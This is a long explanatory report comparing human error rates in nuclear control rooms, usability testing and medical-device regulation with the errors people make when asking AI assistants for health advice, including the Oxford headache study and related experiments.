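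Training made no difference on the simplest tasks. The students and the operators each compared one value with another more than 1,200 times without an error. When they had to identify the overall state of the plant, the students made 9 errors in 30 attempts and the operators made none in 30. Thirty attempts without an error don't prove that operators never fail, and a Bayesian calculation by Park and colleagues puts the operators' average error probability at 1.6%, with an upper bound of about 6%. The students' average is 31%, with a lower bound of 18%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

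The choice of simulator could matter more than training. On the simpler simulator, licensed operators made errors in 15 of 43 tasks that required continual adjustment, compared with 1 of 128 on the more realistic one. The manoeuvres differed, which probably explains part of the gap, but both results belong to the same HuREX task type. An analyst who looked up a single rate for that type could be wrong by a factor of 40.

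SHEEP's students were studying nuclear engineering and had taken courses on reactor theory and control, so they were also far from ordinary members of the public.

The Korean data also show that crews in digital control rooms corrected 15 of their 27 errors in gathering information, after either the operator or a colleague noticed the error. Crews were least likely to correct errors in interpreting the situation. Students also had the most trouble with interpretation, and someone trying to work out what a headache means might too.

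### Errors in everyday computing

People who build spreadsheets have more in common with users of AI assistants than reactor operators do. They often choose their own tasks, have little formal training and work without anyone checking the result. Raymond Panko, who has reviewed research on spreadsheet errors since the 1990s, estimates that a few percent of formula cells contain errors.

Rates of this size matter because a spreadsheet contains many formulas. If each formula has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in a sheet with 100 formulas is

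1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Audits of spreadsheets in real use have found errors in most of them. An error rate of 2% per formula can describe the same performance as a rate of 87% per spreadsheet, because a spreadsheet contains many formulas. Error rates for users of AI assistants need the same care, since a rate that looks harmless per message may be worrying per conversation.

Two studies in the IDHEAS-DATA tables also concern ordinary limits of memory. Altmann and colleagues trained volunteers to carry out a sequence of steps on a computer and then interrupted them. Without an interruption, the volunteers lost their place 2% of the time. The rate rose to 4% after an interruption of 3 seconds, 10% after 13 seconds and 14% after 22 seconds.

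Prinzo and colleagues studied thousands of radio transmissions in which pilots repeated instructions back to air traffic controllers. The error rate was 3.6% when a transmission contained five items, 11% when it contained 11, and more than 50% when it contained over 20. These percentages would not apply directly to users of an assistant, who can reread its answer. But a user who reads a long answer once and then acts from memory is in a similar position to the pilots.

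### Carrying results from one task to another

IDHEAS-DATA is an attempt to make such results useful for tasks that nobody has studied. NRC staff first describe what the people in a study had to do. In the radio study, pilots heard an instruction, held it in memory and repeated it. The staff then assign the errors to one of the method's five mental functions (here, understanding) and the conditions to one or more of its performance influencing factors (here, task complexity). They also note anything else that may have affected the result, for example that nobody checked the pilots' work and that some flights involved emergencies. The error rates then count as evidence about any task that requires people to take in the same number of items.

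Turning the evidence into the numbers that analysts use requires more judgement. Xing and colleagues describe several rules that the staff followed:

- They gave most weight to data from nuclear plants and simulators, then to other industries, then to laboratory experiments, and then to expert opinion.
- If a task involved two mental functions and the study did not separate them, they divided the error rate equally between the two.
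- If a condition had worsened some other measure of performance, but nobody had linked that measure to error rates, they gave the condition a weight of 1.2. If the only evidence was ratings, observations or analyses of past accidents, they gave it 1.1.
- They compared the results with expert estimates and the rates of reported events, and adjusted some values within their range of uncertainty.

The staff did all this by hand in 2019 because they had too little data for a stable statistical fit. Their weights of 1.1 and 1.2 are easy to misread. An analyst who sees a weight of 1.1 for a teamwork problem, which raises the predicted error rate by only 10%, may conclude that teamwork hardly matters, but nobody had measured its effect on errors.

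Some of the data help to settle how the effects of bad conditions on error rates combine. Patten and colleagues found that experienced drivers made errors 12% of the time in a simple task. The rate was 21% for inexperienced drivers in the simple task and 25% for experienced drivers in a complex one. Adding the two increases predicts a rate of 34% for inexperienced drivers in the complex task, whereas multiplying the two ratios predicts 44%. The observed rate was 32%, which favours adding the effects, as IDHEAS-ECA does, over multiplying them, as SPAR-H does, although Xing and colleagues doubt that any single rule fits every combination.

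The draft also includes a warning that nobody had independently verified its data points. The NRC released the final version, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025) in July.

### When the information is wrong

The nearest equivalent to wrong advice from an assistant is in the draft's table on incomplete and unreliable information. In one study, Sarter and colleagues had pilots fly a simulator in icing conditions under time pressure. Pilots failed to prevent a stall in 7.9% of cases with an accurate and timely status display, and in 20.6% without the display. When 30% of the information on the display was unreliable, they failed in 73.6% of cases, much more often than with no display at all.

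A test with nuclear operators produced a similar failure rate. The crews had lost the normal water supply to the steam generators, and their instructions were to start emergency cooling once the level in two of the three fell below 12%. But two gauges had stuck at 14% and 16% while the real level kept falling. Seven of ten crews did not start the cooling in time. Following the instructions exactly would not have helped, because the stuck gauges would never have shown 12%.

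The table also contains estimates by six experts of how often a licensed crew would fail to consult a second source of information. They put the probability at 1.2% if the main source was obviously wrong and at 32% if it was not. (For these estimates and for the first two figures on icing, the draft's text reverses the conditions given in its table. The table's version is the plausible one.)

These results suggest that a test of an AI assistant should include errors that look right as well as obvious ones. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary users because the pilots had little time, the crews were dealing with several faults at once, and the 32% figure is an opinion about trained people whose colleagues check their work.

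### Testing the predictions

Analysts normally use HRA for events that rarely or never happen, so they seldom find out whether their predictions were right. Two projects tested HRA predictions against how operators performed in simulators.

The larger project, which the NRC's report *The International HRA Empirical Study* summarises, took place at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators faced two kinds of emergency, a ruptured steam generator tube and a total loss of feedwater, each in an ordinary and a complicated version. Thirteen teams of analysts estimated the probabilities of 15 defined failures, using methods that included THERP, HEART and SPAR-H. The analysts did not know how the crews had performed, and the staff who analysed the crews' performance did not know the predictions.

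The analysts often underestimated how likely crews were to fail at the hardest tasks. In the complicated version of the tube rupture, the radiation indicators that would normally point to the leak had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not identify and isolate the damaged steam generator as required. Many of the analyst teams' estimates for this task were too low to be consistent with that result. Some teams had ignored the thinking that operators must do while they follow a procedure. Others had correctly identified what would make the task difficult but had not raised their failure probabilities to match.

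Many teams also ranked the tasks in the wrong order, and some gave very easy and very hard tasks error probabilities that differed by less than a factor of ten. Every method sometimes underestimated error, so a regulator could not rely on any of them for a safe upper limit.

Analysts also disagreed with each other. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, which covers both projects, excludes the highest and lowest estimates for each task. The remaining estimates differed by a factor of about 30 to 100 for the tube rupture and about 10 for the loss of feedwater.

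In the Halden project, most methods had only one team, so a disagreement could come from the method or the people using it. In the second project, in the United States, two or three teams used each of four methods. Only four crews took part, in three scenarios. For most tasks, the teams' estimates of the error probability differed by a factor of 10 to 30. All the teams agreed on which task was easiest, but their estimates for it differed by a factor of about 1,000. They again tended to underestimate the error probability for the hardest tasks.

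Both projects had too few crews to test predictions of low error probabilities. When no crew failed at a task, the result ruled out only probabilities above roughly 0.1, leaving a range of about three orders of magnitude. The evidence that analysts underestimate how often crews fail at hard tasks is much stronger, because many crews failed at them. But those failures did not necessarily endanger the plant, because the projects set stricter criteria for success than risk assessments usually do.

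The Halden results also cast doubt on how analysts treat dependence. Every crew that missed the first deadline for starting emergency cooling still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most of the analysts' teams had used equations based on THERP's and predicted more failures than occurred. They had considered whether the same people were acting in the same place, but the crews also had more time and new information.

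An earlier British test gave a more favourable result. Barry Kirwan and colleagues reported in 1997 that 30 assessors used three methods, including THERP and HEART, to estimate 30 error rates that the researchers already knew. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the known rate. This accuracy is enough to distinguish an error rate of 1 in 10 from 1 in 10,000, but not to tell which of two similar designs has the lower error rate.

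### Is an error probability worth having?

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel, who developed CREAM, one of the methods tested at Halden, thinks there is a more fundamental problem than poor data. In *Human Reliability Assessment in Context* (2005), he argues that analysts were wrong to copy the engineering approach to hardware, which divides a machine into parts and finds a failure rate for each, because a person's work doesn't divide in the same way. In his view, failures depend on the context in which people act, so analysts should study how that context varies instead of looking for the error probability of each action.

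The simulator studies partly support Hollnagel. Crews with similar training and the same procedures moved through the emergencies in different ways. Their early choices changed the state of the plant and the timing of later signals, so two crews could reach the same step in different situations. Most HRA methods don't model this variation. Opinion in standards bodies has also moved in his direction. The second edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Guidance on human aspects of dependability* (2025) puts less emphasis than the first on determining error rates, and more on how organisations can support their workers.

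Defenders of error probabilities answer, as Swain and Guttmann did, that rough values are enough for comparisons. An engineer choosing which of 20 tasks to redesign mainly needs to know which are most likely to fail. Leaving people out of a risk assessment would also amount to assuming they never fail. The Energy Institute's industry guide, *Estimating human error probabilities in quantitative risk assessment*, supports this view but warns that credible estimates require considerable expertise.

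The defence depends on the rankings being right, and many of those at Halden were wrong. It is strongest when the differences between tasks are large and the analyst has correctly identified what makes each one difficult. Hollnagel's objection applies most strongly to a table that assigns an action the same number wherever it occurs, and much less to a rate that researchers have measured for a particular task, interface and group of people.

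### Which figures apply to someone at home?

Almost none of the absolute error rates from control rooms apply to a person asking a chatbot about a headache. Control-room operators are licensed, regularly retrained, and have written procedures. Researchers can count an operator's opportunities for error because the procedures specify the required steps, such as checking a particular valve. No document lists the facts a worried person should mention to a chatbot, so researchers can count omissions only if they fix the case in advance, as Bean and colleagues did with their written medical scenarios.

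Recovery rates transfer even less well, since the Korean crews' corrections include those that depended on a colleague.

The size of a multiplier depends on the error rate it starts from, so multipliers are harder to apply to new tasks than they seem, even though they describe the effect of a condition and not a whole task. Inexperience multiplied the drivers' error rate by 1.75 in the simple task but by only 1.3 in the complex one. If lay users often fail even under good conditions, multipliers from nuclear work will exaggerate the effect of bad conditions.

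General patterns in how people fail are the results most likely to carry over. Interruptions make people lose their place, long messages exceed their memory, and they miss plausible errors more easily than obvious ones. NRC staff rank laboratory experiments below nuclear simulator data because they want to predict what operators will do. For home users, that order should probably be reversed, since volunteers working alone at a computer resemble them more closely than a licensed crew does. Still, the patterns mainly help researchers decide which conditions to test with real users.

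Direct measurement is also more practical for AI assistants than for reactors. If 30 of 100 participants make an error, the true rate for people like them is probably between about 22% and 40%. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is harder to establish, because researchers would need about 30,000 trials without an error to be reasonably confident that the true rate was no higher. Nuclear engineers rely on tables and judgement partly because the errors they care about are rare. Developers can count common user errors, such as leaving out a symptom, and need a model only for the rare sequences in which several errors combine to cause serious harm.

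## How do usability engineers and regulators test for use error?

Usability engineers test a product on a small number of people, find out why those people make mistakes, change the design and test it again. They seldom calculate error probabilities. The FDA recommends this approach to makers of medical devices. The agency ranks use errors by severity because their probability is "very difficult to determine", and because many appear only when people try the device.

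The FDA revised its 2016 guidance in August 2026, but the consultancy summary *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (Emergo by UL, 2026) describes the revision as a clarification that leaves the core expectations unchanged. Another consultancy, Research Collective, reports that the new definitions draw more directly on IEC 62366-1, the international standard for the usability engineering of medical devices. That standard sets out a similar process and also lets manufacturers use severity to choose scenarios for the final evaluation.

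### From a list of tasks to a finished design

The FDA uses a blood glucose meter as a simple example. Its manufacturer would start by describing who will use the meter, where they will use it, and everything they will see, hear or touch, including the packaging and instructions. Diabetes can damage eyesight and nerves, so some users will have trouble reading a small display. The manufacturer would also search complaints, recalls and incident databases for problems with similar products.

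The team then does a task analysis. Using the meter takes seven steps: insert a test strip, prick a finger, apply the blood, wait, read the number, interpret it, and decide what to do. For each step, the team asks what users might do wrong, why they might do it, and what harm could follow. The possible harm determines which steps are critical tasks. People also take the last three steps with an AI assistant's answer.

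Use errors often surprise the analysts who try to predict them on paper, so the manufacturer also runs formative evaluations, which are early tests meant to improve the design. Participants try a mock-up or prototype, and researchers may ask them to think aloud or stop them to discuss a problem. Employees can take part, although they may be too familiar with the product. The FDA warns against using these tests to estimate how often errors will occur, since participants may be more capable or careful than real users.

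When a test reveals a hazard, the manufacturer has three kinds of remedy, in order of preference:

1. Change the design so that the error is impossible or less likely, for example with a connector that fits only the right port.
2. Add a protective measure, such as a low-battery alert.
3. Give users information, through warnings in the manual or through training.

Information comes last because users may not have the manual at hand and tend to forget their training. By this ranking, a line under a chat window telling users to check important answers is one of the weakest protections. An assistant that asks how suddenly a headache began before giving advice has a safer design.

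### The validation test

Once the design is final, the manufacturer runs a validation test to find out whether the intended users can operate the device without serious use errors. This test has stricter rules than the formative ones:

- It includes at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Lay users and professionals count as separate groups, as do children and adults.
- Participants perform every critical task under realistic conditions, including dim light or distractions if real users would face them.
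- Nobody thinks aloud or gets help from the moderator. The instructions are available if real users would have them, but nobody tells participants to read them.
- Participants get the same training as real users, followed by time to forget some of it. If real users would get no training, neither do participants.
- The manufacturer defines success for each task before the test begins.

Observers record use errors and close calls, in which a participant makes an error but recovers before it causes harm. They can't observe whether someone has understood a warning, so they ask open questions about it afterwards. Every participant also has an interview, but the FDA does not accept interviews as a substitute for observation because some people make several errors without noticing any of them.

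The manufacturer then looks for the root cause of each problem. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants begin to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. In the interviews, they say the on-screen options confused them, and two participants who made no error report the same confusion. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the next test.

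Some errors remain after every reasonable redesign. In another example, several people skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and know the risk of infection, but say "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept this residual risk because further changes to the interface would probably not help and the meter's benefits outweigh the danger. That conclusion depends on infections being fairly rare, so the manufacturer still needs a rough estimate of their probability, even though it did not use probability to choose what to test.

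The FDA does not accept a promise to correct a serious design flaw in a later version. It accepts new instructions or extra training as a remedy only if the manufacturer has shown through testing that they work. This standard would be demanding for developers of AI assistants, who routinely release a model and improve it later.

### When the FDA wants to see the results

FDA guidance that took effect in August 2026 covers which human factors evidence manufacturers should submit. The agency explained it in a July briefing, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). If a new device has critical tasks, or a change to an existing device affects them, the manufacturer considers how complex the interface is, whether similar interfaces have a history of use errors, and whether the existing safeguards are adequate. An infusion pump that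 moves from a monochrome screen to a touchscreen needs a new validation test, but a single-use lancet of a familiar type does not, even though using it involves critical tasks.

These categories affect what manufacturers submit, but the FDA expects them to consider use error in every case. Device type alone does not determine whether human factors work is required. Manufacturers follow their own procedures to decide when to run a validation test.

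Fiala and Maiorana's (2026) slides for the briefing include the table that manufacturers fill in for each task. It has columns for the possible error, the resulting harm and its severity, but none for probability. However, the FDA's 2022 draft of the guidance defined use-related risk as a combination of probability and severity.

In one example on the slides, a company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut, without changing the interface. The FDA asks only for a short statement that the change does not affect human factors. The same reasoning would be risky for an AI assistant. A new model behind the same chat window may make fewer errors but express them more convincingly, and users may check its answers less often. A regulator could avoid this by treating the assistant's replies as part of the interface, since they are the main thing users read.

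### How much can 15 people reveal?

If a proportion p of users would make a particular error, and the test includes n randomly chosen users, then

P(at least one participant makes the error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In a test with 15 participants, an error that 10% of users make has a 79% chance of appearing at least once, while an error that 1% of users make has a 14% chance.

A test with no errors also leaves the true error rate quite uncertain. After n trials without an error, the highest error rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 15 participants with one trial each, this is about 18%. For larger tests it is close to 3/n, so showing that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error.

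| Participants | Chance of seeing a 10% error | Chance of seeing a 1% error | Chance of seeing a 0.1% error | Highest rate compatible with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 18% |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 9.5% |
| 100 | Over 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 300 | Over 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1% |
| 3,000 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.1% |

One error among 15 participants is also compatible with a wide range of true error rates, from about 0.2% to 32%.

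The FDA's minimum of 15 rests on an experiment that Faulkner published in 2003. She observed 60 people using one piece of software and then checked how many of the known problems smaller samples would have found. Samples of five found 86% on average, but the worst found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. Doubling the sample to 30 raised the average by only two percentage points.

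These percentages are based only on problems that the 60 people encountered. An error that 1% of users make has a 55% chance of affecting none of 60 people, in which case it would not be on the list. The experiment therefore supports 15 as a good number for finding common problems but provides little evidence about rare ones.

The FDA rejects the idea of a statistically correct sample size, because the formula assumes a known probability and people vary widely in how likely they are to have trouble. These differences do not invalidate the formula if the participants are a random sample, because p is then the average across all users. They matter a great deal if the manufacturer recruits whoever is easiest to find. They also explain why each group needs its own 15 participants. Suppose a fifth of users are older, and 30% of them make an error that nobody else makes. A mixed group of 15 would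 reveal the error with probability 0.60, but 15 older users would almost certainly reveal it.

Small tests can also confirm that a redesign has removed a common error. If one user in five made the error with the old design and the new design were no better, 15 new participants would all avoid it only 3.5% of the time. For an error that one user in 15 makes, they would all avoid it 36% of the time, so a second test in which nobody makes the error is weak evidence that the redesign worked.

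### What counts as a normal error rate?

Outside medicine, usability researchers do publish average rates. Jeff Sauro compiled results from many usability tests and found an average completion rate of 78% across more than 1,100 tasks. In a set of 719 tasks, mostly with consumer and business software, users made an average of 0.7 errors per task, and about one task in ten was free of errors.

These averages are far higher than most of the error rates in nuclear databases, but they measure different things. Many of the errors were slips that users could easily correct, such as clicking on the wrong menu. Researchers also tend to choose tasks they expect to cause trouble. The averages are therefore a poor estimate of how often a use error causes harm, but they are a good reason not to assume that ordinary people nearly always succeed.

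When the product is an AI assistant, completion rates can also count bad advice as a success. The volunteer with the simulated brain bleed who was told to lie down had asked a question and received a clear answer, so a test that measured only whether people got an answer would have recorded a success. A researcher has to define success by the decision the user makes. The FDA's rule that manufacturers define successful performance in advance and observe it directly would help with this.

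### What do the rules for AI require?

The EU's AI Act, the broadest of these laws, deals with both foreseeable misuse and automation bias. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to estimate and evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to consider how much knowledge and training it can expect users to have. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output.

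High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. A general assistant does not become high-risk merely because people ask it about their health. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models require adversarial testing, which assumes that the user is an attacker.

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Cooley, a law firm, reports that an amending regulation extending their deadlines entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that will turn the legal requirements into working procedures. Those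 standards could still specify tests with users. The Act requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider sets in advance, but it makes testing in real-world conditions optional, so a provider might try to comply without observing any users.

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary profile for managing the risks of generative AI, including ordinary chatbots. One of its 12 risk categories, "human-AI configuration", covers automation bias, over-reliance, emotional attachment and unjustified aversion to AI. The profile suggests that organisations involve end users in prototyping and testing, with scenarios that include crises.

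The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) has a narrower purpose, which is to clarify when software that helps with medical decisions counts as a medical device. The full text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), sets out four conditions that software must meet to fall outside the definition:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
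- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Automation bias is relevant to the last condition. The FDA expects it to be worse in urgent situations, when professionals have too little time to consider other information, so software for time-critical decisions fails the condition. To meet it, developers should describe the data and methods behind a recommendation in plain language and point out missing information about the patient. The guidance says that in "some cases" they "may need to perform usability testing" to find out whether their explanations work. It doesn't suggest tests with users anywhere else.

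Without such a test, the condition mostly concerns what the software makes possible. A doctor may have every source on the screen and still accept the recommendation without opening any of them. A developer could measure this by giving doctors some cases with wrong recommendations and recording how often they notice the error.

The exemption covers only software for professionals. Software that gives patients or their carers recommendations about the patient's care meets the definition of a device, although the FDA has other policies of not regulating some low-risk products. The definition depends on the maker's intended use, so a general assistant may fall outside it if the company does not offer it for medical purposes. Someone asking such an assistant about a sudden headache would then not have the protection of a validation test.

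| Rule or guidance | Systems covered | Tests with users |
|---|---|---|
| FDA human factors guidance | Medical devices | Recommended where errors could cause serious harm |
| IEC 62366-1 | Medical devices | A final evaluation is required, normally with users |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 14 | High-risk AI systems | Testing is required, but not explicitly with users |
| NIST generative AI profile | Generative AI of any kind | Suggested, voluntary |
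| FDA decision support guidance | Software that supports medical decisions | May be needed in some cases |

### Severity or numbers for an AI assistant?

Choosing test tasks by severity works well for a product with a fixed purpose. Using a glucose meter takes seven steps, and participants can go through all the critical ones in one session. But people ask an AI assistant about chest pain, house wiring, debts and custody disputes, and each subject includes tasks that could cause serious harm. A developer can't test them all, and severity alone does not help much in choosing between them.

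How often people attempt a task also matters. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 conversations a month about sudden headaches, and users leave out a vital symptom in 30% of them. Suppose it also has a million conversations a month about medicines, and users misread a dose in 0.1% of them. Either error could be fatal. Users would leave out a vital symptom 300 times a month and misread a dose 1,000 times. A test with 15 people for each task would almost certainly reveal the missing symptoms, but it would have only a 1.5% chance of revealing a misread dose.

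In open-ended use, many different rare errors can also add up. If an assistant had 100 distinct problems, each affecting 1% of users, users would run into one of them on average. A test in which 15 people encountered every relevant situation would expose about 14 of the 100 problems. Fixing those 14 would still leave most of the risk in place.

A validation test also assumes a final design, but developers change their models often. An assistant can give different answers to nearly the same message, as one did to the two volunteers with the headache, so fifteen sessions are a small sample of the assistant's behaviour as well as of its users.

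Numerical estimates have their own weaknesses. An analyst can't assign a probability to an error that nobody has thought of, and small observational tests are good at revealing such errors. The HRA predictions discussed earlier were often wrong by large factors, especially for difficult tasks. A developer that regards a 2% error rate as acceptable may also stop there, even if one extra question from the assistant would halve the rate. The FDA's approach makes this less likely, because a manufacturer that could reduce a serious error through redesign should do so whether one participant made the error or five did.

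But many changes to an assistant reduce one error and increase another. Asking five questions before answering may prompt people to mention a symptom they left out, but some may give up before they reach the advice to call an ambulance. Watching 15 people can alert the developer to both problems. To decide whether the change saves more people than it harms, the developer also needs to estimate how often each problem happens.

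For most developers, the sensible course is to choose scenarios by severity, run small tests to find the errors and their causes, and then count the serious errors in larger samples. About 300 participants per scenario would be enough to detect most errors that affect 1% of users. Errors that affect 1 user in 1,000 would require about 3,000 participants, and recruiting that many for every dangerous subject is rarely practical. For these errors, developers will have to rely on records of real use or on calculations that combine the rates of more common failures.

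## How do users go wrong when they ask an assistant for advice?

The headache case comes from a University of Oxford experiment that tracked whether correct medical information from the model made it into the user's final decision. Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios and answered as if the symptoms were their own.

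The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. Three doctors revised each one until they agreed on the right response, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient in that situation should consider. Each scenario also contained irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

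The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group consulted GPT-4o, another Llama 3, and a third Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. The study collected 600 answers from each group between August and October 2024.

Every participant had to say which health service they needed and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. The first answer was correct if it matched the doctors' choice exactly, and the second if at least one of the conditions they named was on the doctors' list.

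### From the model's knowledge to the user's answer

The models did far better alone than people did with their help.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
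| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right service | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used a model, which puts the control group's success rate at no more than about 48%. The four groups did about equally well at choosing a service. The models therefore provided no measurable uplift over a search engine on either outcome.

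The ratios between successive figures in the first three rows are not pure conditional probabilities. For GPT-4o, 65.7 divided by 94.7 is 0.69, and 34.5 divided by 65.7 is 0.53, but we can't conclude from this that 31% of the correct answers were lost while people were asking and 47% of the rest while they were reading.

The first ratio compares two different tests. In the test without users, the researchers gave the model the full scenario and asked it to name conditions. In the test with users, a participant might ask only whether to see a doctor, and the model could answer sensibly without naming any condition. The drop from 94.7% to 65.7% therefore reflects missing facts, differences in what people asked for and the model's own mistakes in conversation. Treating it all as user error would exaggerate the users' part.

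The second ratio has a different problem, because participants could name a condition that the model had never mentioned. Suppose that 10% of people did so when GPT-4o had mentioned nothing relevant. They would account for 3.4 of the 34.5 percentage points, and of the people to whom GPT-4o had mentioned a relevant condition, at most 47% would have passed one on, instead of 53%. The ratio is therefore an upper limit, which makes it more useful than the first. Even if everyone who named a relevant condition had seen GPT-4o mention one, nearly half the people who saw one mentioned did not name any. A risk estimate that reuses these figures has to treat them as upper limits.

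The choice of service matters more for safety, since it determines whether a sick person gets treatment in time. Here the models' own errors were the larger problem. Alone, the models chose the wrong service 43.7% of the time on average, and participants using them did so about 57% of the time. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and the model with users could have been due to chance. Even with perfect communication, many people would have chosen the wrong service, although "wrong" here includes going to an emergency department when the doctors preferred an ambulance.

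### Leaving out the fact that matters

The researchers read 30 conversations to find out what had gone wrong, choosing one at random for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. One participant with the gallstones scenario asked Command R+ for advice without saying where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

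In 7 of those 16 conversations, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. If all seven eventually gave enough information, nine of the 30 conversations never contained the necessary facts. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 35% to 70%, and the share that stayed incomplete from about 17% to 48%. These are still among the few direct estimates of a human error probability (HEP) for asking an assistant a question.

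The two headache conversations differed by one such fact. Both participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints GPT-4o's replies, which raised the possibility of meningitis or a brain haemorrhage for the participant who mentioned the sudden onset and suggested a migraine or tension headache for the other.

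GPT-4o also failed by not asking how the headache began. A severe headache with a stiff neck is alarming enough that a doctor would ask. One pair of conversations does not prove that the missing word changed the answer, because a model can give different answers to identical messages.

Doctors do not expect patients to know which facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's experience and a well-formed medical question the "preformulation gap", and points out that closing it has always been the job of the doctor who takes the history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Most tests of medical models begin after somebody has already turned the patient's experience into a well-formed question.

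### Does it help to ask the user questions?

The best evidence that questions help comes from people with real symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google experiment in which 13,917 Fitbit app users discussed their symptoms with one of five versions of an assistant, all built on the same kind of model. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. Two worked through the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse. The last two had to hold a conversation of several turns but could choose their own questions.

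The four versions that interviewed the user were on average 27.57% more accurate than the one that did not. An answer counted as accurate if the assistant's list of five possible diagnoses included the diagnosis the participant later reported receiving from a health professional. The success rate was 77.5% when the questions came from a medical textbook and 72.1% when they came from the model, a gap that could be due to chance. A developer may therefore be able to prevent many errors of omission without writing a separate questionnaire for every complaint.

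Breda and colleagues measured whether the assistant's list was right, but not whether participants understood it or chose the right kind of care. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and those reports could be mistaken. The company had enrolled about 40,000 people, but only about a third completed a conversation. An interview that improves the advice doesn't help people who abandon it, and in an emergency the extra minutes it takes could also matter.

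Clarifying questions seem to annoy users less than developers might fear. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people in the United States asked two assistants their own health questions. One assistant asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, and the other in 8.0%. Participants were more satisfied with the first and rated it higher for how efficiently it got them to an answer. But this assistant always displayed a provisional answer beside its questions, so people could get something useful without answering them all. That design would also protect someone who gives up early, provided that the provisional answer errs towards caution.

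### When the missing fact arrives late

A user who remembers a symptom halfway through a conversation has begun what the engineers call a recovery. Whether it succeeds depends on how the model uses the new fact. In two of the 30 Oxford conversations, the model's first suggestions were correct, but it added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports a related weakness in simulated emergency triage, where models stuck to the patient's first complaint and made poor use of later information.

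The weakness extends beyond medicine. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues took complete instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems, cut them into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal one piece per message. Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models. It recovered almost completely when the researchers put all the pieces into one message, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. The models tended to guess at the missing details, produce a full answer too early and then build on it. Newer models may do better, but the experiment is a reason not to count every late addition as a successful recovery. It also suggests that a user who has left something out can get a better answer by starting a new conversation and putting everything in the first message.

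Another experiment separates facts that the patient forgets from facts that no patient could supply. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* tested GPT-4o on 218 examination questions about neurosurgery. The model answered 78.4% correctly when it had the full written case, and 30.3% when it had to get the facts by talking to a patient played by another model. Much of a neurosurgical case is examination findings and test results, and when a second agent supplied those, the score rose to 61.8%. About two thirds of the drop therefore came from missing clinical data, and the remaining 17 percentage points are a better indication of the loss due to the conversation itself. The same caution applies to any comparison between a complete case and a chat, including the Oxford one, although its scenarios contained only what a patient at home would know.

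### Questions that suggest their own answer

People also steer assistants towards the answer they expect or hope for. Several Oxford participants mainly asked closed questions, such as whether their symptoms could be related to stress. A model can truthfully answer yes without mentioning the dangerous possibility. In two other conversations, the model focused on a single term in the message that was not central to the case, which in one of them was "Saudi Arabia".

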